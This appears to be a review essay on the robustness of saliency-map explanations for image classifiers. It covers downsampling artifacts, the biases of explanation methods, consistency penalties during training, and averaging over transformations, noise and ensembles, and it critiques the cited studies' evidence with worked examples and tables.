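A network may recognize a dog by its head or by its hind legs. If a rotation makes the head harder to recognize, the network can rely on the legs instead and return nearly the same output. Buono, Sheikholharam Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, argue that much of large networks' robustness comes from this redundancy. They propose Relative Attention Shift, which is meant to measure how much a network reorganizes its internal computation to keep the same output, and Feature Dispersion, which is meant to measure how widely that reorganization spreads. They think an unstable saliency map can be a sign of a robust network, because the network has other features it can use.

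Buono and colleagues' account is only a plausible hypothesis for now, because their paper is too short to support it. They announce a theorem that redundancy implies robustness, as well as tests on ImageNet-scale classifiers, but they give no proof, no formula for either measure and no table of results. They describe the paper as a condensed summary of three ongoing projects.

The digit experiments of Moskalev and colleagues provide better evidence, since networks trained with augmentation appeared to learn separate features for each orientation. But those networks were small perceptrons without convolutions, so their design did not favor reusing a feature in another position. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it may need fewer separate features, at least for shifts.

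If redundancy is a major cause, some kinds of augmentation could make maps less stable. Random erasing and CutMix often cover the most obvious evidence, which encourages a network to learn more than one way to recognize a class. Tětková and Hansen's ResNet50s were both trained with these two augmentations, so comparing the two networks can't show whether this happens.

To test whether the network relies on different features after the rotation, one could find the internal units that respond to the head and turn them off for both the original picture and the rotated one. If the margin falls by the same amount in both, the network still relied on the head after the rotation, and a change in features can't explain the new map.

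### Patterns left by downsampling

Most image networks shrink their feature maps several times. A layer with a stride of 2 computes its output only at every second position, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. Both leave a pattern in the gradient that is tied to the pixel grid rather than the picture's content.

Striding can keep a gradient map from following a shifted picture, even when the output stays the same. For example, a network that reads a row of four pixels with a stride of 2 might output $f = x_1 + x_3$, skipping the other two pixels. For the picture (2, 2, 3, 3), the output is 5. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping around to the front, gives (3, 2, 2, 3), and the output is still 5. The gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0) both times, but a map that followed the picture would now be (0, 1, 0, 1). The correlation between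 the two is −1. After a shift of two pixels, the gradient would match the shifted map perfectly.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found such patterns in real networks. Gradient-based maps contained far more fine-grained variation than maps from methods that only query the network's outputs. In a ResNet50, this variation jumped at each max-pooling step. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient back to the cell with the largest value in each window and nothing to its neighbours, which produces a checkerboard. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly, and replacing max-pooling with it greatly reduced the effect. The same jumps appeared in an untrained ResNet50, so neither training nor augmentation is needed to produce them.

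Their remedy is to filter the finest detail out of the gradient before computing the map. They chose the cut-off that gave the most faithful maps on one set of ImageNet pictures and tested it on 1,280 others. Faithfulness combines two tests, removing the highest-scored pixels and restoring them to an empty picture. Stability is the distance between the maps before and after adding noise, so lower values are better:

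| Explanation method | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness, filtered | Distance under noise, original | Distance under noise, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

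Filtering made four of the seven gradient-based methods more stable on this network. Integrated Gradients became slightly less stable, as did two methods whose distances were already close to zero. Plain gradients still changed a lot after filtering, so fine-grained patterns cause only part of their instability.

Pooling is only one source of this fine detail. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies in general. For example, the ripple in $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is tiny but dominates the function's slope. A network without pooling could therefore still have noisy maps.

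Downsampling also affects the predictions. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss moved or resized 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel, and the predicted class changed up to 30% of the time. A network that shrinks the picture 60-fold in each direction can be expected to be exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600. Blurring each feature map before shrinking it should help, but the nonlinearities can undo the benefit. In an example from the paper, a signal and its shifted copy both add up to 8 after blurring and shrinking, but once a threshold removes the small values, the totals are 0 and 6.

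Augmentation helped mostly with pictures similar to the training set. Azulay and Weiss ranked pictures by this similarity and found that a one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted class of the most similar ones, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar. All of these pictures were cropped like the training pictures, so the difference came from their content and composition. A small network without any downsampling was fully invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as one with downsampling. However, this design needs too much computation for large pictures.

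Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, are more positive about training. They measured how fast a network's output starts to change when a transformation begins. For a rotation $R_\theta$ by an angle $\theta$, this rate is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} f(R_\theta x)\Big|_{\theta=0} = \nabla f(x)\cdot v$$

where $v$ lists how fast each pixel changes as the picture starts to turn. The chain rule splits the rate into contributions from each layer. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. The breakdown for ResNet-50 was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests a common cause.

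Across 410 pretrained classifiers, more accurate networks had smaller errors, and vision transformers did as well as convolutional networks of the same accuracy. For a ResNeXt-50, an improved training recipe with stronger augmentation reduced the error about as much as adding blur did for the similar ResNet-50. But the recipe also changed other things, and Gruver and colleagues note that MixUp and CutMix, which contributed to its success, have no obvious connection to equivariance. Errors were also larger on unfamiliar data, such as medical images.

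Their result is good evidence that better training makes the output more stable, but it doesn't imply that saliency maps become more stable too. The formula involves only the component of the gradient along $v$, so the rest of the map could stay as unstable as before. Muzellec and colleagues, who did examine the maps, report no comparison of different augmentations.

One could test whether the grid pattern is an important cause without retraining the network. A ResNet50 shrinks the picture 32-fold in each direction, so if the grid pattern is important, the maps should follow a 32-pixel shift of the picture much better than a 31-pixel shift. Neither shift requires interpolation. If the maps follow both equally badly, the cause lies elsewhere.

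### What the explanation method adds or hides

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that a saliency map can be stable for reasons that have little to do with the prediction. They proved that, in a shallow convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Plain gradients in the same network look like random noise.

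A ReLU passes a signal only for filters that match the current image patch at least slightly, so the remaining filters all point roughly towards the patch. Guided Backpropagation adds these filters using only positive weights. Their components in other directions cancel, so the sum resembles the patch. An ordinary gradient also includes negative weights, so its sum does not resemble the patch.

In trained networks, Guided Backpropagation recovers the picture only partly, because the filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. Its maps still depend little on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that a trained VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

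A saliency map that copied the image would score very well in a stability test, because it would rotate with the image and its Pearson correlation with the original would stay at 1 if a constant were added to every pixel. Guided Backpropagation's high scores in Tětková and Hansen's test are consistent with this.

Some forms of LRP have a related weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied rules that pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices gives almost the same pattern whatever it starts from. For example, take the matrix

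$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the later layers assign all the relevance to the first unit, three steps turn it into (14, 13). If they assign it all to the second, the result is (13, 14), so the map barely depends on which unit received the relevance. In a VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" in a picture of both animals were nearly identical. A common rule that also includes negative contributions, with weights of 2 and 1, had the same problem.

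Tětková and Hansen's EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, the steadiest LRP composites under rotation, use these two rules in the convolutional layers. Some of their stability may therefore come from ignoring the later layers, where a change of evidence could show up. Both composites also had good pixel-flipping scores, but they could score well even while ignoring those layers, because a map that marks the main object will usually find important pixels without identifying what distinguishes one class from another.

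Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend such methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They interpret the maps as the input information that the network uses, not as scores of importance. They argue that this explains why the methods do well in tests that remove high-scored pixels and why the maps change little when the network's weights are randomized. But they also prove that a random network with one wide hidden layer produces a map close to the whole input, so a map's resemblance to the input is weak evidence that a trained network used that information.

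Grad-CAM can also hide changes because its grid is coarse, often only 7 by 7 cells. If a network switched from using a dog's eye to using its nose, and both were in the same cell, the map would hardly change. Buono and colleagues show a square, a triangle and a circle that all produce the same pattern after enlargement from 7 to 224 pixels. Grad-CAM's stability scores are useful for checking whether the network used the same general area, but they don't show that it used the same details.

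An experimenter could find out how much stability comes from the explanation method by repeating the stability test on a network with random weights. If the random network's maps follow a rotation as well as the trained network's maps do, the stability is not evidence of what the trained network learned. In the molecule study by Hartog and colleagues, random networks gave nearly the same distances as trained ones.

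### Noisy method or changed evidence?

Return to the dog whose heatmap moved from the head to the hind legs after a rotation. The table compares the two ways of reading the new map:

| | The method is noisy | The network changed its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original picture | Head | Head |
| Evidence in the rotated picture | Head | Hind legs |
| The map of the rotated picture is | Wrong | Right |
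| Hiding the head in the rotated picture | Margin falls a lot | Margin hardly falls |
| Hiding the hind legs in the rotated picture | Margin hardly falls | Margin falls a lot |
| What needs fixing | The explanation method | The network |

A faithfulness test on both pictures could tell these cases apart. The experimenter rotates each picture's map to align with the other picture, so that each picture has two maps, its own and a borrowed one. For each map, the experimenter hides the top-scored tenth of the pixels, and hides a random tenth as a control. If hiding the pixels chosen by each picture's own map affects the prediction more, the network probably relied on different evidence in the two pictures. If one map works better on both pictures, the evidence probably stayed the same and the other map was wrong. If neither works better than random pixels, neither map is very informative about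 the prediction.

The test should record the margin, because a probability near 1 may barely change even when much of the evidence is lost. It also has to hide regions both separately and together, because they may be redundant. Suppose the head contributes 8, the legs contribute 7, and the margin is the larger of the two. Hiding the head lowers the margin only from 8 to 7 and hiding the legs leaves it unchanged, so both regions look unimportant, even though hiding both would lower it to 0.

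What replaces the hidden pixels can also decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches from breast scans and measured the average confidence that remained, so lower values mean more faithful maps. With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order 0.355. When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention layers, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, so the same maps that had looked barely better than random now looked clearly informative. Their classifier was only 57% accurate, so the exact figures may not carry over. But if black patches disrupt the network this much, a comparison of two maps could easily miss a real switch.

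Tětková and Hansen ran pixel flipping only on the original pictures, so their study can't separate causes inside the network from causes in the explanation method. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where we already know whether the network changed. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the input without affecting the model, the changes in the maps had to come from the explanation methods. In the panda experiment, the prediction changed but Guided Backpropagation's map stayed steady, so the map failed to reflect a real difference.

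Other comparisons show that both the network and the explanation method affect stability. Moskalev and colleagues removed the instability by building exact invariance into the network, without changing the method. Tětková and Hansen got very different stability scores from a single network by changing only the method.

Plain gradients don't fit into either column of the table. They are calculated without randomness, so when a gradient map changes, the network's slopes have changed. But those slopes may have little to do with why the network chose "dog". Muzellec and colleagues found that a gradient without its finest detail predicted small changes in the output almost as well as the full gradient. Filtering out this detail also made plain gradients steadier and more faithful, which suggests that much of the unstable part wasn't important evidence.

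However, this conclusion depends on the faithfulness measure, and Muzellec and colleagues had chosen the filter to maximize that measure. Another measure, the correlation between the scores of random sets of pixels and the effect of removing them, barely changed. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also warns that smoothing by averaging over altered inputs can move an explanation away from the original model. A smoother map may therefore be steadier partly because it describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

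## Training or averaging for stable explanations directly

Training with data augmentation doesn't directly keep saliency maps stable, because its loss has no term for them. Some researchers add such a term, called a consistency penalty, and train the network with it. Others average many maps, which can be done without changing the network. If a penalty made the maps more stable with little drop in accuracy, that would show that accurate networks with stable maps exist and that ordinary training doesn't find them.

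### What the penalty adds to the loss

With augmentation alone, the loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ and alteration $t$ is $L(\theta; t(x), y)$. Jiao and colleagues write the version with a penalty as

$$L(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(e(t(x)),\; t(e(x))\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, computed here on the unaltered picture, though a developer could also use altered pictures. In the second term, $D$ measures how far the map of the altered picture is from the original picture's map after the same alteration.

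Suppose two networks both give "dog" a probability of 0.95 before and after a rotation. Network A puts 80% of its saliency on the head and 20% on the hind legs in both pictures. Network B does the same for the original but reverses the shares after the rotation. If $D$ is the squared distance between the shares and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the losses are:

| | Classification loss | $D$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
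| Network A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Network B | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Augmentation alone can't tell these networks apart, but the penalty favours A.

A network can also lower the penalty without basing its predictions on more stable evidence. If $D$ compares raw gradients, halving every logit halves the gradients and cuts the squared distance to a quarter. A map that always highlights a disc in the middle of the picture has zero penalty under flips. The choice of map and distance therefore matters as much as $\lambda$.

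### Penalties on gradient-based maps

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, penalized the squared distance between the gradient maps of a handwritten digit and an altered copy. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 so that shrinking the gradients wouldn't lower the penalty. For every batch, they searched for alterations that disrupted the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. The total change allowed was large, roughly equivalent to turning nine or ten of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white.

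They then ran the same kind of search on test pictures and measured the overlap between the highest-scored quarter of the pixels before and after. Two unrelated maps would overlap by 25%.

| Training | Overlap after the search |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% |
| Adversarial, for classification | 58.5% |
| With the penalty on map differences | more than 80% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, even with a very large $\lambda$, so this small network could have both stable gradient maps and accurate predictions. However, the test used the same explanation method and search as the training, and digits are much simpler than photographs.

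The second row is less favourable to adversarial training than the results of Chen, Wu and colleagues, who found a clear improvement on the same digits. They used Integrated Gradients and compared only the top 100 pixels. The search by Levine and colleagues may also have allowed larger changes than those used in the adversarial training.

Later work applied penalties to Grad-CAM. Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, borrowed an idea from self-supervised learning, where a contrastive loss pulls together two versions of the same example and pushes different examples apart. They applied it to the maps, and called the method Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). A typical loss of this type for picture $i$ in a batch of $n$ is

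$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s[e(t(x_i)),\, t(e(x_i))]/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(s[e(t(x_i)),\, t(e(x_j))]/\tau\big)}$$

where $s$ is a similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from poor ones. The denominator rules out the disc in the middle. If all 32 pictures in a batch had the same map, the fraction would be 1/32 and the loss 3.5, although a plain penalty would be zero.

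Pillai and colleagues report that CGC made Grad-CAM maps agree better with human annotations at comparable accuracy, and that it raised accuracy when training data were limited and the classes were hard to tell apart. Better agreement with annotations doesn't imply that the maps are more stable, though.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined adversarial training with a penalty on Grad-CAM maps. Their method, EGAT, adds three groups of terms to the classification loss. The first keeps the class probabilities and the map similar when an attack alters the picture. The second pulls the map towards a guide that marks the regions the network should use. The third trains on mixtures of two pictures from the same class. It pushes the map of each mixture to match a mixture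 of the two pictures' maps, and it encourages sparse maps.

EGAT raised accuracy under attack on each of eight photo collections, including from 4.2% to 55.7% on LabelMe and from 38.5% to 98.2% on Caltech101. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed within about three percentage points of that from ordinary training. Chen and colleagues report that EGAT adds 16% to training time.

The evidence on stability is much more limited, consisting of heatmaps for three pictures before and after an attack, with no stability score. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the map penalty, because they never remove it alone. Removing the adversarial part also removes the penalty on changed probabilities.

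EGAT's guide is also a problem. To avoid human annotation, EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the picture, on the grounds that it captures contrast and object boundaries. For a black dog on snow, this would pull the map towards the snow. A map that resembles the picture can also look stable for the same reason that Guided Backpropagation's maps do.

EGAT's faithfulness results are mixed. Removing the highlighted pixels lowered the probability more with EGAT than with ordinary training on seven of the eight collections, which is an improvement. But keeping only the highlighted pixels preserved less of the probability on seven of the eight, which is worse.

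### Jiao and colleagues' penalty on the evidence

In July 2026, Jiao and colleagues proposed a penalty that doesn't use gradient maps at all. To avoid training on unfaithful maps, they search directly for the parts of a picture that support the prediction. Starting from a pretrained network, the method works as follows:

1. It divides the picture into 16 regions and starts from an all-black image.
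2. A search procedure called LIMA reveals one region at a time and always picks the one with the highest score. The score combines the probability of the class when only the chosen regions are visible, the network's general confidence, and how far the probability falls when those regions are hidden.
3. The search stops once the visible regions alone give the class a probability of 0.7. The chosen regions, in order, become the target.
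4. The method flips or otherwise transforms the picture, and transforms the target regions with it.
5. A ranking loss penalizes the network if, at any step, another region scores higher than the target region or comes within a margin $\delta$ of it. A further term penalizes the network if the target regions together don't reach 0.7 in the transformed picture.

With $q_i(r)$ for the score when region $r$ joins the regions already chosen at step $i$, and $r_i^*$ for the target, each rival region $r$ contributes

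$$\max\big(0,\; q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)$$

Suppose the search on the original dog picture chose the head first. In the flipped picture, the head scores 1.5, the hind legs 1.6 and the grass 0.4. With a margin of 0.1, the hind legs contribute 0.2 to the loss and the grass contributes nothing. Training then raises the head's score relative to the hind legs' score.

The targets come from the network's own behaviour, so a poor target could reinforce a mistake. Jiao and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only when the network classifies the original picture correctly and confidently and the chosen regions cover a small enough part of it. For other pictures, they use only the classification loss.

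The penalty is applied at one training step in 20 to save time, but a pass through ImageNet still took 5.4 hours on one processor, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training. CGC took just as long and needed 64.2 GB of memory instead of 38.9 GB, because penalizing a gradient map requires differentiating the gradient again.

They also reran CGC and an older penalty, GC, replacing Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method for transformers. The results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, were:

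| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Search-based penalty | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

Stability is the overlap between the regions that LIMA finds before and after a flip. Insertion and deletion are the average probability of the class as regions are added or removed in LIMA's order. On the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23.

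### How much of the gain is real?

All the scores in the table except accuracy use LIMA, the explanation method that the new penalty trains. GC and CGC trained Grad-ECLIP maps, so the comparison disadvantages them. Their low scores suggest that steadier gradient maps don't lead to steadier LIMA regions, but the scores don't show whether the gradient maps became steadier. A fair comparison would test every network with both explanation methods.

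Where Jiao and colleagues used both LIMA and Grad-ECLIP, the gain was much larger with LIMA. On ViT-B/16, the share of the explanation that fell on the labelled object rose from 0.551 to 0.683 with LIMA and from 0.740 to 0.750 with Grad-ECLIP.

The stability score also rewards smaller regions. It divides the shared area by the combined area, and if the combined area exceeds two thirds of the picture, it multiplies the result by the share of the picture left over. Suppose each search picked regions at random that covered a share $a$ of the picture. The expected score would be roughly

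$$\frac{a}{2-a} \quad\text{or, for large regions,}\quad \frac{a}{2-a}\,(1-a)^2$$

The baseline's regions covered 55% of the picture on average, which gives 0.08. The paper gives three different areas for ViT-B/16 after training with the penalty, and two of them are for what appears to be the same network on the same data:

| Average area | Stability expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 55% (baseline) | 0.08 |
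| 24% | 0.14 |
| 31% | 0.18 |
| 37% | 0.23 |

The chance level therefore rises by between 0.06 and 0.15, while the measured score rose by 0.13. Smaller regions alone could account for between about half of the gain and all of it, though this estimate is rough because real regions vary in size and cluster around the object. But a version that searched using only the confidence score reached a stability of 0.25 with regions that still covered 55% of the picture, so size can't explain that gain.

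Smaller regions might not require consistent evidence either. Training with the penalty repeatedly presents the network with pictures that have most regions blacked out and rewards it for recognizing the class. This resembles augmentation by erasing and could by itself teach the network to reach 0.7 with fewer regions. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger than $\lambda = 0.01$ also made little difference, raising stability from 0.29 to 0.34.

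A good control would train on the same partly hidden pictures without requiring the regions to match after a flip. Jiao and colleagues trained a version without the ranking loss, but they report only its accuracy.

The paper also doesn't say whether the baseline had the same fine-tuning as the other networks, though its results are identical to those for $\lambda = 0$. The fine-tuning apparently always included random flips and crops, so GC and CGC were trained on the transformation used in the test. The baseline's pretraining very probably included flips too.

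If so, we can learn something about augmentation from the baseline's score of 0.14. LIMA uses no gradients, and flipping an image needs no interpolation. If the network gave exactly the same output for every partly hidden picture and its mirror image, a search that ran the same way on both would pick the same regions, mirrored. The low score means the outputs differed enough to change which regions were picked, although a small difference is enough when two regions score almost equally. Noisy gradients therefore can't be the only reason explanations change.

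The paper tests the stability of explanations only under flips. For other transformations, it reports accuracy instead, on two convolutional networks. ResNet-50 gained an average of 0.55 percentage points on cropped, rotated, warped and scaled pictures and lost 0.12 on unaltered ones. ConvNeXt-B gained an average of 0.33 points on the transformed pictures, although its accuracy fell slightly under rotation and cropping, and it lost 0.30 on unaltered ones. These changes are small for a method meant to make a network rely on the same evidence when a picture is transformed.

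The preprint is also unfinished. It still contains the drafting note "The ImageNet-P metric name must be inserted after it is verified", and it cites a table for accuracies under geometric transformations that aren't in the table. The method is promising, but the doubling of stability needs to be tested with a second explanation method and a measure that doesn't depend on area.

### Averaging over transformed pictures

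Averaging can make explanations stable without new training. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging any explanation over all the transformations in a group makes it exactly invariant to them. When they tested this on explanations that indicate whether a concept is present, invariance rose steadily as they included more transformations.

A saliency map should be equivariant, so one has to turn each map back before averaging:

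$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} e(gx)$$

To see why this works, replace $x$ with a transformed picture $hx$ and write $k = gh$, so that $g^{-1} = hk^{-1}$. As $g$ runs through the group, so does $k$, and

$$\bar e(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} h\,k^{-1} e(kx) = h\,\bar e(x)$$

The result holds for any explanation method, including a bad one. Take a method that returns the nine-pixel map from the first section for both a picture and its mirror image:

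```
Original map    Mirror map,     Average
                turned back
8  2  0         0  2  8         4    2  4
5  1  0         0  1  5         2.5  1  2.5
0  0  0         0  0  0         0    0  0
```

The average is perfectly equivariant, but the background in the top right corner scores as high as the content on the left. Similarly, if a network relied on a dog's head in one picture and its hind legs in the mirror image, the averaged map would highlight both parts in both pictures and hide the fact that the network used different ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend reading such an average as an explanation of the whole set of equivalent pictures. They prefer methods that are robust by design, and say that averaging makes sense only if the model is invariant.

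For gradients, one can meet that condition by averaging the predictions too. Let $F(x)$ be the average of the logit $f(gx)$ over the group. For flips and quarter turns, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\nabla f(gx)$$

This is exactly the averaged gradient map. A developer who also predicts with $F$ therefore has an invariant classifier and a stable map that describes it. If the developer keeps predicting with $f$, the map shows users the gradient of a function other than the one making the predictions.

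Flips and quarter turns together make eight transformations, so each map requires computing eight gradients. The guarantee doesn't extend to rotations of up to 18 degrees, because two of them can add up to 36 degrees, so the set isn't a group. Averaging over these rotations should still help, but it would give only approximate stability, and interpolation would blur the map.

### Averaging over noise

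The same reasoning applies to SmoothGrad, because the average gradient over noisy copies of a picture is the gradient of the average output:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

The map is therefore exact for a smoothed classifier but only approximate for the one that made the prediction. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation when computing the map is a similar compromise. Smoothing the feature maps during training, however, changes the network itself.

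In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) define stability as agreement between the maps of separately trained networks, not between the maps of a picture and its altered copy. They proved that stronger noise lowers their upper bound on disagreement between the networks' maps. It also raises their bound on the distance from the original gradient map, which grows in proportion to the noise's standard deviation.

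They then compared pairs of ResNet50s, smoothing with noise at 15% of the pixel range and 100 copies per map. The table gives the overlap of the 500 highest-scored pixels:

| Explanation method | Different training pictures: original | Smoothed | Different recipes: original | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.072 | 0.141 |
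| Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.070 | 0.165 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for gradients, but the overlap remained low, so much of what a gradient map highlights is evidently specific to one trained network. A single training run can also be misleading, because two networks trained with the same recipe on separate halves of the ImageNet data had gradient maps almost as different as those of two networks trained with different recipes.

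A smoothed map may differ more from the original gradient without being less faithful to how the network made its prediction, because some of the fine detail that smoothing removes may have had little effect on that prediction, as Muzellec and colleagues' filtering suggested.

Levine and colleagues showed that a variant of SmoothGrad can even come with a guarantee. Before averaging, Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the highest-scored share of pixels in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it ranked near the top. Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels must stay in the top $K$ after any alteration of total size $\rho$ if

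$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge h_{[2K-i]}$$

For example, with $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, an average of 0.60 on the left becomes 0.48, so the condition holds if the average on the right is at most 0.48.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation and covers only small changes to the image. SmoothGrad's usual 50 noisy copies leave too much sampling error, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192 per map. They tested a $\rho$ of 0.03 on ImageNet, which allows a change of about 8 steps out of 255 in a single colour value, or far less than one step if every value changes equally. Rotating an image changes it much more than this limit allows.

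### Averaging over networks

Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks changes both the prediction and the map, and augmentation is essential to this approach. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* and *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* prove that, with augmentation, the average can be equivariant even if the individual networks aren't. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) adds that, for very wide networks, the average converges to a group convolutional network, which has the symmetry built into its layers.

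The proofs concern an average over an unlimited number of networks, but real ensembles are small. To see what size might be enough, suppose that each network's map is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a part of its own. Let the shared part make up 20% of the variance, and let the individual parts for a picture and its flipped copy be unrelated. The individual parts then cancel out as the ensemble grows. In an ensemble of $M$ networks, the shared part makes up

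$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8/M}$$

of the variance. With augmentation, the shared part follows the flip exactly, so this share is also the correlation between the two aligned maps. Without augmentation, the shared part might follow the flip less well, say with a correlation of 0.5:

| Networks in the ensemble | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

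These numbers are invented, but they show how augmentation could substantially affect what networks learn in common while leaving any one network's maps unstable. Tětková and Hansen compared single networks, where such an effect would be hardest to see.

Training 20 networks takes 20 times as much compute as training one, which few developers would accept for a more stable saliency map. The experiment would still be feasible on a small dataset. If augmentation helped more as the ensemble grew, the instability that remains in a single network's maps after augmentation would come largely from randomness in its training.
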